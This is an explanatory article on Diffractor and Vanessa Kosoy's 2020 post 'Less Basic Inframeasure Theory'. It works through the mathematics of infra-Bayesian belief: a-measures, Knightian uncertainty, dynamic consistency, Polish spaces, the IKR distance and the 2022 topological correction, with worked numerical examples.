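# "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory": the 2020 extension of the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism

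## The post and the ideas it builds on

"Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" is a long mathematical post on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making advanced AI systems do what people intend. Alex Appel, who writes there as Diffractor, published it in December 2020 as joint work with Vanessa Kosoy. It develops the mathematics of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of belief and decision for agents that cannot describe their world exactly. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its beliefs with a set of generalized probability distributions, rather than the single probability distribution a Bayesian agent uses, and rates an action by the lowest expected payoff that any member of the set gives.

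The post belongs to a sequence that Appel and Kosoy began in the summer of 2020. It continues "Basic Inframeasure Theory", which Appel makes a mandatory prerequisite. That earlier post came out on 27 August 2020, together with a companion on decision theory. The December post contains four theorems and 58 propositions, and the proofs fill eight further posts. Appel calls it a "miscellaneous grab-bag of results", which is a fair description, since its topics include the choice of underlying space, conditional probability, a notion of distance, Markov chains and entropy. Appel warned that it had received less editing than its predecessors and offered to walk readers through it.

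### An agent smaller than its world

Guarantees for Bayesian learners usually rest on realizability, the condition that one of the agent's hypotheses describes the true environment perfectly. If it holds, the agent should eventually act as though it had always known the right hypothesis. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, argue that an agent in the real world can never meet this condition. They reason that the world contains the agent, and perhaps more complex agents too, so it always takes more computation than the agent's learning algorithm and cannot be among the hypotheses the agent can compute. They compare this with Solomonoff induction, an idealized Bayesian method whose hypotheses are computer programs. Running it requires a halting oracle, a device that no program can imitate, so none of its hypotheses describes a world containing one.

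This is called non-realizability. The field has long had good results for learning from data without assuming realizability. Diffractor and Vanessa found few such results for reinforcement learning, where the agent's actions affect what it sees next. Even for passive Bayesian inference, the best result they found also assumed ergodicity, which roughly means that long-run averages in the environment settle down.

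Their solution is to use hypotheses that describe only some properties of the environment. For example, an infinite sequence of bits may come from a process far too complicated for the agent to model, but the agent may still notice that every other bit is a 0. A hypothesis can then be the set of all probability distributions over bit sequences that have this property, which leaves the remaining bits unconstrained. An earlier paper, *Forecasting Using Incomplete Models*, already described a predictor that takes a countable list of such properties and whose forecasts come to fit every one that the sequence has. An agent also has to choose actions, so it needs a way to rate them when its belief is a set of distributions.

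### Knightian uncertainty and Murphy

Knightian uncertainty is uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities. Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads lies in [0.3, 0.7], and assigns no probabilities within that range. A bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails then has an expected payoff anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, and its infra-Bayesian value is the lowest of these, 0.3. The opposite bet, which pays 1 on tails and 0 on heads, is also worth 0.3, because its worst case is a coin that lands heads with chance 0.7.

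Appel and Kosoy personify the choice of the worst case as Murphy, an adversary who sees what the agent does and picks the least favourable option that the agent's beliefs allow. Murphy stands for a minimum in a formula, so no real adversary has to exist. If none does, the agent does better than its estimate. Worst-case reasoning guarantees that the bet on heads has an expected payoff of at least 0.3, whichever coin in the range is the real one. Best-case reasoning over the same set would give no such guarantee.

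If a worst-case agent puts every possibility, including a meteor strike, into a single set, every action has the same dismal value and the agent has no basis for choosing. The theory avoids this paralysis by letting an agent assign ordinary probabilities to several hypotheses, each of which is a set. Suppose the coin hypothesis gets 95% and a hypothesis of unavoidable doom, worth 0 whatever the agent does, gets 5%. Two actions worth 0.3 and 0.5 under the coin hypothesis are then worth 0.285 and 0.475 overall, so their ranking is unchanged. A disaster hypothesis affects the choice only if some actions do better under it than others, and then only in proportion to its probability. Whether the agent is paralysed therefore depends heavily on which ignorance it puts inside a set and which it spreads over a prior.

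### Why plain sets of distributions are not enough

When an agent observes something, conditioning each distribution in its set on the observation discards how well each one predicted it. For example, if one distribution gave the observation a probability of 0.5 and another gave it 0.01, both have a total mass of 1 after conditioning, even though the first gave it fifty times the probability. Leaving the distributions unscaled after the update keeps this information, because the first then has a total mass of 0.5 and the second 0.01.

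A small game from Diffractor and Vanessa shows that this is still not enough. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments. In COPY, the agent gets 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 whenever the coin lands tails; when the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

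| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Name the side that came up | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Saying "tails" every time is the best plan (the two policies missing from the table do no better than 0.25). Suppose the coin then lands heads. If the agent considers only what can still happen, saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, while saying "tails" earns 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. Both choices have a worst case of 0, so the agent is now indifferent between them, even though its plan was to say "tails".

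The agent has forgotten the payoff on the other branch. Had the coin landed tails, the agent would have said "tails", which contributes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to its expected reward in COPY and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. With those amounts added back, "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, while "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst cases are 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", the same as in the original plan.

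Economists and philosophers call this agreement between earlier plans and later choices dynamic consistency. One reason for a later self to defer to an earlier one is that Bayesians already do so, since Bayes' rule is the rule that keeps their later choices in line with the plan that looked best under the prior. A second reason comes from Kosoy's interest in learning algorithms. Guarantees about learning apply to performance measured from the starting point, and an agent that drops its plan halfway can lose them.

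### A-measures

An a-measure, short for affine measure, carries this extra information. It is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure (like a probability distribution, but with any nonnegative total mass) and b is a nonnegative number. We can also write it as (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution and λ is the total mass of m. After an observation, λ records how much probability this candidate assigned to what the agent saw, and b is the expected payoff already settled in the branches that the observation ruled out.

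Let f be a function that gives the payoff of each outcome, and write m(f) for its expected value under m, which is λ times its expected value under μ. The value of f under the a-measure is m(f) + b. If λ = 0.5, b = 0.5 and heads has a chance of 0.2 under μ, a bet that pays 1 on heads has the value 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.6. These numbers would arise, for example, if half the probability went to a branch that did not happen, where the agent would have earned 1 for sure, and heads had a chance of 0.2 in the remaining half.

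A belief is a set H of a-measures, and its expectation is the lowest value that any of them gives:

h(f) = inf { m(f) + b : (m, b) ∈ H }

Here "inf" is the greatest lower bound, which is the minimum wherever there is one. In this example, H contains two a-measures. B is the one just described, and A is an ordinary distribution (λ = 1, b = 0) with a 0.9 chance of heads. For the bet on heads, A gives 0.9 and B gives 0.6, so h(f) = 0.6. If the stakes are halved, A gives 0.45 and B gives 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.55. Murphy therefore switches from B to A, and the value is 0.45, more than half of 0.6. This can't happen with a set of ordinary distributions, because halving all payoffs halves every expected value.

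An infradistribution must also satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1, meaning that a certain payoff of 0 or 1 is worth exactly that amount. The pair A and B meets both conditions. A set that doesn't, such as the beliefs in the coin game right after the observation, must be shifted and rescaled, much as one would rescale a utility function to run from 0 to 1. This is impossible only if h(0) = h(1). In that case, the worst Murphy can do is hand over a fixed amount regardless of f, so no choice makes a difference. This failure corresponds to a Bayesian conditioning on an event of probability zero.

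### Two descriptions of one belief

Sets that look very different can give every f the same value. Adding the halfway mixture of A and B to H changes nothing, since its value always lies between theirs (0.75 for the bet on heads). Adding a copy of B with b raised from 0.5 to 0.6 also changes nothing, because the copy gives every payoff function 0.1 more than B does and so is never the minimum. Appel and Kosoy therefore add all mixtures, all limits, and all copies with a larger b, none of which changes any value. The result is a standard form for the belief, a closed convex set that extends upwards forever in the b direction.

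Nearly all of this set is redundant, because h(f) can be computed from its minimal points alone. These are the a-measures whose b cannot be lowered without leaving H. The minimal points also identify the belief, since "Basic Inframeasure Theory" proves that two closed convex sets with different minimal points give different values to at least one payoff function. Much of the later theory therefore classifies infradistributions by the λ and b of their minimal points.

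One can also drop the set H and keep only the functional h, the rule that turns payoff functions into values. The central result of the August post, which Appel and Kosoy call LF-duality after the mathematicians Legendre and Fenchel, is that this loses no information. Given h, one recovers H as the set of all pairs (m, b) for which m(f) + b ≥ h(f) holds for every f. Each payoff function f excludes the pairs that would give it a value below h(f), and H consists of the pairs that remain. In the earlier coin example, a value of 0.3 for the bet on heads excludes every coin with a chance of heads below 0.3, and a value of 0.3 for the bet on tails excludes every coin with a chance of heads above 0.7, which leaves the original interval from 0.3 to 0.7.

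To arise in this way, a functional h must be monotone (a payoff that is at least as good everywhere is worth at least as much) and concave, and it must satisfy a continuity condition and the normalization. Concavity means that a mixture of two payoffs is worth at least the mixture of their values. With the coin, half a bet on heads plus half a bet on tails is a sure 0.5, although each bet alone is worth only 0.3, because Murphy's choice no longer affects the payoff. An ordinary probability distribution satisfies the same conditions, with linearity in place of concavity. Appel and Kosoy consider this the essential reason so many concepts of probability theory have counterparts for infradistributions. In practice, they first define a new operation on functionals, where the definition is often one line long, and then work out what it does to sets.

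### The debt to imprecise probability

Appel and Kosoy came across the existing literature on sets of distributions and worst-case expectations after they had worked out the basics independently. Appel points to the lower previsions in Peter Walley's textbook *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* and to Shige Peng's nonlinear expectations.

De Cooman and Zaffalon summarize Walley's theory in *Updating Beliefs with Incomplete Observations*. Someone's lower prevision for a gamble is the highest price below which they are always willing to buy it, and their upper prevision is the lowest price above which they are always willing to sell it. For the bet that the coin lands heads, these are 0.3 and 0.7, and between them the person has no preference. Walley calls lower previsions coherent if they meet three conditions: a gamble is worth at least its worst outcome, two gambles together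 are worth at least the sum of their separate values, and multiplying the stakes by a nonnegative number multiplies the value by the same number. The coherent lower previsions are exactly the worst-case expectations of closed convex sets of probability distributions, called credal sets. Among infradistributions, these are the ones Appel calls crisp. The pair A and B breaks the third condition, so it falls outside Walley's theory. According to nLab's *infra-Bayesianism*, infradistributions generalize credal sets, which generalize probability distributions.

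Appel argues that dynamically consistent updating requires going further, and that earlier work on imprecise probability does not seem to have done so. An example from de Cooman and Zaffalon can serve as a test case. A patient is healthy with probability 0.99, and a medical test detects the disease without error, but the result goes missing. Nobody knows why results go missing, and it may happen only to healthy patients' results or only to sick patients'. De Cooman and Zaffalon conclude that the probability that the patient is healthy may now lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and they accept the resulting indecision.

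Suppose the patient also has a ticket that pays 1 if they are healthy, and will be offered 0.5 for it if the result goes missing. Before the test, keeping the ticket is worth 0.99 regardless of how results get lost. Planning to sell is worth 0.495 in the worst case, where all the healthy results and no others disappear. But once the result is missing, a worst-case reasoner using the new interval would value the ticket at 0 and sell it. If each candidate explanation instead retains its λ and b, keeping the ticket is still worth 0.99 under all of them, so the patient keeps it.

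This confirms Appel's claim, except that an agent that fixes its entire policy before the first observation and never revises it can use a credal set and be consistent without any b. The richer objects are for agents that want to update as they go and still act as the best initial plan would have prescribed.

### What the August post left undone

"Basic Inframeasure Theory" sets all this up for compact metric spaces, such as the unit interval, the surface of a sphere or the set of infinite bit strings. The real line and the natural numbers are not compact, and one needs the natural numbers to describe an agent that is unsure how to weigh an infinite numbered list of hypotheses. The August post also covers only payoff functions with values between 0 and 1. That suits a bounded utility function, but ordinary probability theory has no such limit. For infradistributions, one cannot just scale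 a larger payoff down to fit, since halving the stakes in the example of A and B did not halve the value.

The restriction to [0, 1] also complicated the bookkeeping. If no payoff exceeds 1, a measure can have some negative mass as long as b is large enough to offset it, and the August definitions had to include such signed pairs to pad each set completely. Appel and Kosoy covered mixtures, updates and the transfer of a belief along a continuous function, but postponed most other operations, including products. The December post first rebuilds the duality for larger spaces and all bounded continuous payoffs, then covers these operations.

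## Infradistributions on larger spaces, and the later correction

In the December post, h assigns a value to every bounded continuous payoff function on a Polish space X. Polish spaces are a broad class that includes the natural numbers and the real line. Appel writes CB(X) for the set of these payoff functions, ‖f‖ for the greatest absolute value of f, and □X for the space of infradistributions over X.

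### Payoffs outside [0, 1]

Appel spent a month trying to define a good distance between infradistributions that are defined only on [0, 1]-valued functions, and gave up. Distances do work for infradistributions defined on the larger class of functions, as do several operations for combining beliefs. These infradistributions can also be used to take the expectation of a quantity such as a temperature or a debt.

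Allowing all bounded payoffs also simplifies the sets, because the only padding left is a larger b. The August padding included signed measures, such as one with mass −0.3 on an outcome and b = 0.3. Adding it never lowers the value of a payoff in [0, 1], but with a payoff of 2 on that outcome it contributes −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3.

Appel lists three drawbacks. One is that the new infradistributions carry information that an agent with a bounded utility function can never use. On a space with a single outcome, a payoff function is a number c. An a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0 gives it the value c. Adding a second a-measure with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5 makes the value min(c, 0.5c + 0.5), which equals c for every c up to 1 but is 1.5 for c = 2. In the theory, the beliefs with and without the second a-measure are different, although they give the same value for every c in [0, 1].

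The normalization h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1 also becomes somewhat arbitrary. It used to fix the values of the worst and best possible payoffs, but 1 is no longer the best. Appel admits that requiring h(−1) = −1 would make as much sense, and keeps the old rule for lack of a better one. Finally, isotonic infradistributions, a class closely tied to scoring rules that reward honest forecasts, behave well only in the [0, 1] setting.

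Appel considered a third extension, to measurable functions, and decided against it. These include functions with jumps, such as the one that is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for all others, which an agent needs to update on observing that a number is positive. The functionals would cause no difficulty, but the sets would have to contain finitely additive measures. Ordinary measures are countably additive, so the mass of the union of an infinite sequence of disjoint sets is the sum of their masses. Finite additivity guarantees this only for finitely many sets. For example, a nonprincipal ultrafilter on the natural numbers gives a measure that assigns mass 0 to each number but mass 1 to the whole set. Appel thought the extension could probably be made to work, but expected subtle trouble throughout the proofs.

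### Polish spaces

A Polish space is a topological space that admits a complete metric and has a countable dense subset. A metric is complete if every sequence whose terms eventually all get arbitrarily close to one another has a limit in the space. The usual distance is complete on the real numbers but not on the fractions, since a sequence of fractions can converge to √2. A countable dense subset is a list of points that can approximate every point as closely as one likes, as the fractions do for the real numbers. Appel values having such a subset because a computer can then work with approximations described by finite data. Polish spaces include all compact metric spaces, the natural numbers, the real line, countable products of Polish spaces, and the space of probability distributions over any Polish space.

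An open subset of a Polish space is also Polish, which tidies up the treatment of updates. After an observation, the agent keeps the points where the likelihood L(x), the chance that x would produce the observation, is above 0. For continuous L this region is open, and the August post had to add its boundary to make it compact. The December post leaves the region as it is and gives it a new complete metric, where d is a metric on X that never exceeds 1:

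(d|L)(x, y) = d(x, y) · min(1/L(x), 1/L(y)) + |1/L(x) − 1/L(y)|

If L(x) = x on the interval from 0 to 1, the points 0.01 and 0.001 are now 900.9 apart instead of 0.009. The terms of a sequence that approaches 0 no longer get arbitrarily close to each other, so the space isn't missing a limit for that sequence. A payoff function can now behave erratically near the boundary, as conditional probabilities often do when the event being conditioned on becomes very unlikely.

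Without compactness, two steps used in many of the August proofs can fail. The proofs extract a convergent subsequence, but the sequence 1, 2, 3, … in the natural numbers has none. They also rely on continuous functions being uniformly continuous, but sin(x²) is continuous on the real line without being uniformly continuous, because it oscillates ever faster as x grows.

### Compact almost-support

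Ordinary probability theory can handle this because every probability distribution on the real line has nearly all of its mass in some bounded interval. For a standard normal distribution, the interval from −3 to 3 contains all but 0.27% of the mass. If two payoff functions agree on that interval, their expectations differ by at most 0.0027 times the largest difference between the functions.

Appel turns this into a condition on infradistributions. A closed set C is an ε-almost-support of h if any two functions f and f′ that agree on C satisfy

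|h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ ε · sup |f − f′|

and h has compact almost-support if a compact C with this property exists for every ε > 0.

The condition limits how much Knightian uncertainty a belief can contain. Suppose an agent knows only that some quantity is a natural number with a mean of at most 10. At most 1% of the probability can lie above 1,000, whichever distribution Murphy picks, so the numbers from 0 to 1,000 form a 0.01-almost-support. An agent that knows nothing about the number has h(f) = inf f. For any finite set of numbers, this h assigns 1 to the constant payoff 1, but 0 to the payoff that is 1 on the set and 0 elsewhere. The two payoffs agree on the set, so no finite set is an ε-almost-support for any ε below 1. Total ignorance is therefore not an infradistribution on the natural numbers, although it is one on a compact space.

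### The two definitions and Theorem 1

In functional form, an infradistribution is a function h from CB(X) to the real numbers that meets five conditions:

1. Monotonicity: if f′ ≥ f everywhere, then h(f′) ≥ h(f).
2. Concavity: h(pf + (1−p)f′) ≥ p·h(f) + (1−p)·h(f′) for every p in [0, 1].
3. Normalization: h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1.
4. Lipschitzness: for some constant k, |h(f) − h(f′)| ≤ k · sup |f − f′| for all f and f′.
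5. Compact almost-support.

In set form, it is a set H of a-measures, again with five conditions:

1. Convexity: H contains every mixture of its members.
2. Closure: H contains all its limits.
3. Upper-completeness: if H contains (m, b), it also contains every copy with a larger b.
4. Projected-compactness: all the measures m that occur in H lie within one compact set of measures.
5. Normalization: some member has b = 0, some member has λ + b = 1, and none has λ + b below 1.

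Theorem 1 states that these are two descriptions of the same objects, with the same translation between them as in August. The normalizations match because h(0) is the lowest b in H and h(1) is the lowest λ + b. Projected-compactness corresponds to Lipschitzness and compact almost-support together. Lipschitzness bounds the total mass of the measures, and compact almost-support keeps that mass from escaping to infinity.

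### The IKR distance

One way to compare two infradistributions is to look for the payoff function on which they disagree most, relative to its size ‖f‖. This generalizes total variation distance, which ignores how close outcomes are to each other. Being sure that a number is 0 and being sure that it is 0.01 are then as far apart as being sure of 0 and being sure of 1,000. The IKR distance also takes into account how steeply the payoff changes:

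d(h, h′) = sup |h(f) − h′(f)| / max(1, Lip f, ‖f‖)

The supremum runs over bounded functions f with a finite Lipschitz constant Lip f, the steepest slope of f. On ordinary probability distributions, this is the Kantorovich-Rubinstein distance.

Suppose a coin's two sides are points at distance 1. One belief allows chances of heads in [0.3, 0.7], and the other allows [0.4, 0.7]. If a payoff f is higher on tails, Murphy chooses 0.7 under both beliefs, so the values agree. If f is higher on heads by s, Murphy chooses 0.3 under the first belief and 0.4 under the second, so the values differ by 0.1s. The slope of f is s, so the ratio can't exceed 0.1. The bet that pays 1 on heads and 0 on tails reaches this bound, so the beliefs are 0.1 apart. If the two sides were 0.1 apart instead, the beliefs would be 0.01 apart.

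Measuring the distance between the sets gives the same figure for the coin. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the greatest distance from a point in either set to the nearest point in the other. Here the furthest point is 0.3, which is 0.1 from the interval [0.4, 0.7]. Appel proves that the IKR distance and the Hausdorff distance between the sets of a-measures are always within a constant factor of each other. Proofs can therefore use convergence of values and convergence of sets interchangeably, and Appel found the sets much easier to handle.

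The December post also shows that the choice of complete metric on X does not affect which sequences of infradistributions converge, and that □X is a Polish space whenever X is. One can therefore define infradistributions over infradistributions.

A family of infradistributions is precompact if every sequence in it has a convergent subsequence. In the December post, a family is precompact exactly when it meets three conditions. First, a single Lipschitz constant must work for the whole family. Second, for every ε, a single compact set must be an ε-almost-support of every member. Third, the family must be b-uniform, which means that for every ε there is one cap on b such that deleting all a-measures with b above the cap, and rebuilding each infradistribution from the rest, moves no member by more than ε.

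A sequence on the single-outcome space shows what the third condition is for. Let h_n(c) = min(c, c/2 + n), so Murphy can either leave the payoff c unchanged or halve it and add n. For any fixed c, h_n(c) equals c once n is large enough, so every value converges to the value under the plain belief h(c) = c. But the IKR distance stays at 1/2 for every n, because |h_n(c) − c| / |c| approaches 1/2 as c grows. The December post does warn that every value can converge without the infradistributions converging in distance.

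### Distances for other kinds of imprecise belief

Chau, Caprio and Muandet (2025), in *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics*, define a similar family of distances for capacities. A capacity ν assigns each event a number from 0 to 1. An event's number is at least as large as that of any event inside it, but the number for a union of disjoint events need not equal the sum of their numbers. Expectations are Choquet integrals. For a payoff f with values in [0, 1], the Choquet integral is the ordinary integral of ν(f ≥ t) over t from 0 to 1. The distance between two capacities is the greatest gap between their Choquet integrals over a chosen class of functions.

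One member of the family, the lower Dudley metric, allows functions with ‖f‖ + Lip f ≤ 1. It puts the two coin beliefs 0.067 apart, slightly less than their IKR distance, because it limits the sum of size and slope instead of the larger of the two. Chau and colleagues state that convergence in this metric is equivalent to convergence of every Choquet integral, which would rule out a gap like the one in the sequence h_n. They derive this from a theorem about function classes that are dense in CB(X). The lower Dudley class is not dense, because it contains no function larger than 1, so the derivation needs a further step.

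The two theories overlap only partly. A credal set determines a capacity, its lower probability ν, which gives each event the smallest probability that any distribution in the set assigns to it. The Choquet integral with respect to ν is at most the worst-case expectation over the set. Chau and colleagues state that the two are equal when ν is 2-monotonic, that is, when ν(A ∪ B) + ν(A ∩ B) ≥ ν(A) + ν(B) for all events A and B. Equality also requires that the credal set contain every distribution compatible with ν.

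To see why, suppose an agent knows only that the first and third of three outcomes are equally likely. A payoff of 1, 0.5 and 0 on the three outcomes has an expectation of 0.5. The lower probability of "first or second" is 0.5 and that of "first" is 0, so the Choquet integral is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.25. The lower probability here is 2-monotonic, but it does not preserve the information that the two chances are equal, which an infradistribution does. Choquet integrals also scale in proportion to the payoffs, so no capacity can represent the beliefs with b above 0 that arise from updating.

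### The 2022 correction

In 2022 Appel, again posting as Diffractor, published *Infra-Topology*, which makes the December treatment of topology obsolete. In it, Appel also reports a mistake in the proof of duality.

The functional h(f) = liminf f(n) on the natural numbers exposed the mistake. It gives the lowest value that f(n) keeps returning to, or arbitrarily close to, as n grows. If f alternates between 0.2 and 0.8, then h(f) = 0.2, and changing the first million values of f doesn't change h(f). The functional is monotone, concave and normalized, with Lipschitz constant 1. By the reasoning of the original proof, it should be the worst case over some set of a-measures.

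No such set exists. Let f_n be 0 on the numbers up to n and 1 on the rest. Since h(f_n) = 1 for every n, every (m, b) in the set would need m(f_n) + b ≥ 1. Because m has finite mass, m(f_n) shrinks to 0 as n grows, so every b would have to be at least 1. But h(0) = 0 requires members with b arbitrarily close to 0.

This Murphy picks a number beyond all finite numbers, which a finitely additive measure can represent and an ordinary measure cannot. Excluding measurable functions had not ruled out such objects, since every function on the natural numbers is continuous. They arose from the proof's use of the Hahn-Banach theorem, which separates points from convex sets with linear functionals. Whether those functionals are genuine measures depends on which payoff functions count as close to one another. The usual choice, uniform closeness across all points, also allows functionals that take limits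 at infinity.

The example does not refute Theorem 1 as the December post states it, because the functional fails the fifth condition, compact almost-support. Changing a payoff from 1 to 0 outside any finite set lowers its liminf from 1 to 0. The gap was in the argument, which did not use the right topology.

The correct topology is the strict topology, which Appel had not heard of when writing the first proof. A sequence of functions converges strictly if it converges uniformly on every compact set and a single bound holds for all the functions. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for μ_n(f_n) to approach μ(f) whenever the distributions μ_n converge to μ. To see why the bound is needed, let μ_n put probability 1/n on the number n + 1 and the rest on 0, and let f_n equal n on numbers greater than n and 0 on all others. Then f_n converges to 0 on every finite set, and μ_n converges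 to the distribution that puts all its probability on 0, but the expectation of f_n under μ_n is always 1.

*Infra-Topology* requires a functional to be continuous in the strict topology, a requirement with two parts. The first, which Appel calls Antiscott-continuity, roughly means that when payoff functions decrease to a limit, their values decrease to the value of that limit. For a monotone, concave functional with Lipschitz constant 1 and h(0) ≥ 0, this is exactly the condition for a set of a-measures to exist. The liminf functional fails it, since the functions f_n decrease to 0 but their values stay at 1. The second part, Scott-continuity, is the corresponding condition for increasing functions, and it keeps the set nearly compact below any given level of b. Total ignorance about a natural number has a set of a-measures but fails Scott-continuity. The payoff functions that are 1 up to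 n and 0 beyond increase to the constant 1 as n grows, but each has value 0.

Strict continuity is also equivalent to a weaker form of compact almost-support, in which the compact set may depend on how large the payoffs can be. For example, suppose Murphy can choose any natural number n but must add n to the payoff, so that h(f) is the lowest value of f(n) + n. If payoffs lie between −5 and 5, Murphy never gains by choosing a number above 10. With no limit on the payoffs, a large enough loss at any number can make Murphy choose it, so no finite set works for all payoff functions. This belief satisfies the new definition but not the old one. Conversely, every functional that meets the December conditions is strictly continuous, and if its Lipschitz constant exceeds 1, dividing by that constant brings it within the repaired duality, so Theorem 1 still holds.

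The distance also changes, with ‖f‖² replacing ‖f‖ in the denominator. This gives less weight to disagreements that appear only at enormous payoffs, and any power above 1 would work. For the sequence h_n(c) = min(c, c/2 + n), the greatest ratio is now 1/(16n), at c = 4n, so the sequence converges, as its values do at each c. The coin beliefs remain 0.1 apart. Apart from one special case at infinity, convergence in the new distance is equivalent to h_n(f_n) approaching h(f) for every strictly convergent sequence of payoff functions f_n with limit f.

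In the corrected theory, the test for compactness no longer requires the b-uniformity condition, and infrakernels, the theory's counterpart of conditional probabilities, are simply the bounded continuous functions into the space of beliefs. That space is still Polish, and it is compact whenever X is. The new objects are inframeasures with Lipschitz constant at most 1, which need not satisfy h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. They include one that assigns ∞ to every payoff and corresponds to the empty set. Much of the theory also works for payoffs in [0, 1], though Appel could not determine whether that version of the space is Polish.

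*Infra-Topology* is 15 pages long, and its proofs, which Appel offered on request, run to 115. Readers can check the liminf example by hand but need the proofs to check the equivalences. Diffractor and Vanessa now describe the notation in their original sequence as obsolete and direct newcomers to Brittany Gelb's "Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism".

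## Kinds of infradistribution and ways to combine them

Appel sorts infradistributions by the λ and b of their minimal points, the a-measures that determine every expectation. Each kind also has its own rule for h, so one can recognize it from either the set of a-measures or h. In the table, a is any nonnegative number and c is any constant.

| Kind | Minimal points | Rule for h |
|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | h(af) = a·h(f) |
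| 1-Lipschitz | λ ≤ 1 | \|h(f) − h(f′)\| ≤ sup \|f − f′\| |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | h(1 + af) = 1 − a + a·h(1 + f) |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | h(c + f) = c + h(f) |
| Crisp | λ = 1 and b = 0 | h(c + af) = c + a·h(f) |
| Sharp | all the probability distributions on one compact set C | h(f) = lowest value of f on C |

Every sharp infradistribution is crisp, and every crisp one is homogeneous, cohomogeneous and C-additive. Conversely, an infradistribution with any two of those last three properties is crisp. For example, homogeneity gives b = 0 and cohomogeneity gives λ + b = 1, so together they give λ = 1. An infradistribution that is either cohomogeneous or C-additive is 1-Lipschitz, since b is never negative. Homogeneity and 1-Lipschitzness together also imply crispness, because normalization rules out a-measures with λ + b below 1.

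The pair A and B from the introduction to a-measures is cohomogeneous but not crisp. Appel suggests reading a point like B, with λ = 0.5 and b = 0.5, as an even chance that the experiment never starts and the agent receives 1. In a C-additive infradistribution, each of Murphy's options is an ordinary distribution, sometimes with a constant added to the payoff. For example, Murphy may choose between a coin that always lands heads and a fair coin, where choosing the fair coin adds 0.01 to the agent's payoff. Homogeneous infradistributions that are not crisp are harder to interpret, because they contain measures with a total mass above 1. One example, on a single outcome, is h(c) = min(c, 2c), which leaves gains unchanged but doubles losses.

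Appel considers crispness the most important of these properties. A crisp infradistribution amounts to a credal set, so the results of imprecise probability apply to it. Its rule for h also suits an agent that collects rewards over time. If the agent has already earned 3 and discounts the future by a factor of 0.9, it values the total at 3 + 0.9·h(f), where f is the future reward, so it can plan without keeping track of what it has earned. Each crisp infradistribution has an optimistic counterpart, −h(−f), which takes the best case over the same set and belongs to a parallel theory of what Appel calls ultradistributions.

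Sharp infradistributions are the counterpart of certainty about a single point in ordinary probability. Murphy picks the worst point of the set C, and no probabilities are involved. The coin with a chance of heads in [0.3, 0.7] is a mixture of a sharp belief and an ordinary one. Murphy picks the side with probability 0.4, and a fair coin decides with probability 0.6. A sharp infradistribution can't itself be made by mixing other crisp ones. Appel thought that sharp infradistributions were almost certainly not the only ones with this property, and a simple example confirms it. If an agent knows only that the first and third of three outcomes are equally likely, its credal set is a line segment from "certainly the second" to an even split between the other two. Mixing two credal sets gives this segment only if both are the segment itself.

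### Union, intersection and change of variables

The infimum of two infradistributions gives each payoff the lower of its two values, min(h₁(f), h₂(f)). In terms of sets, it is the union of the two sets with the missing mixtures and limits added. Murphy chooses which belief applies. Suppose one witness puts a coin's chance of heads in [0.3, 0.5], another puts it in [0.6, 0.7], and the agent has no idea which to trust. Under the infimum, the chance can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, so a bet on heads has a value of 0.3. An agent that trusts each witness with probability 1/2 would instead average the two intervals, getting [0.45, 0.6] and a value of 0.45.

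Aryal, Azam and colleagues (2026) implement both operations for problems with finitely many outcomes in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They call the union a Knightian mixture and the average a classical mixture, and their agent's beliefs can nest the two freely. The program stores only the corners of each set, meaning the minimal points that are not mixtures of others. For the two witnesses, it would keep 0.3 and 0.7 after the union and drop 0.5 and 0.6.

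The supremum combines the information in two beliefs, so its set is the intersection of their sets. Intervals of [0.3, 0.6] and [0.5, 0.8] combine to [0.5, 0.6]. Intervals of [0.1, 0.3] and [0.6, 0.8] do not overlap, so they have no supremum. In general, the supremum is an infradistribution only if the intersection contains an a-measure with b = 0 and one with λ + b = 1. An infinite family has a supremum if every finite subfamily has one.

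One can't always compute the supremum by taking the higher of the two values. Suppose one belief gives the first of three outcomes a probability of at least 0.3, and another gives the second outcome a probability of at least 0.3. A payoff of 1 on either of these outcomes is worth 0.3 under each belief alone, but 0.6 under the two together. The functional definition accounts for this by splitting the payoff between the beliefs:

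sup(h₁, h₂)(f) = sup { p·h₁(f₁) + (1−p)·h₂(f₂) : p·f₁ + (1−p)·f₂ ≤ f }

Here p is 1/2, f₁ has a payoff of 2 on the first outcome, and f₂ has a payoff of 2 on the second. Each function has a value of 0.6 under its own belief, so the average of the two values is also 0.6. The split uses payoffs above 1, which only the December version of the theory allows.

The names "infimum" and "supremum" come from ordering beliefs by how much information they contain, so a belief that leaves Murphy more options counts as lower. Kosoy prefers to order the sets by size, which swaps the two names.

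A continuous function g from X to Y turns a belief h about X into a belief about Y, called the pushforward. The pushforward assigns a payoff function f on Y the value h(f∘g), where (f∘g)(x) = f(g(x)). For example, if g maps each face of a die to "even" or "odd", it turns a belief about which face comes up into a belief about whether the roll is even.

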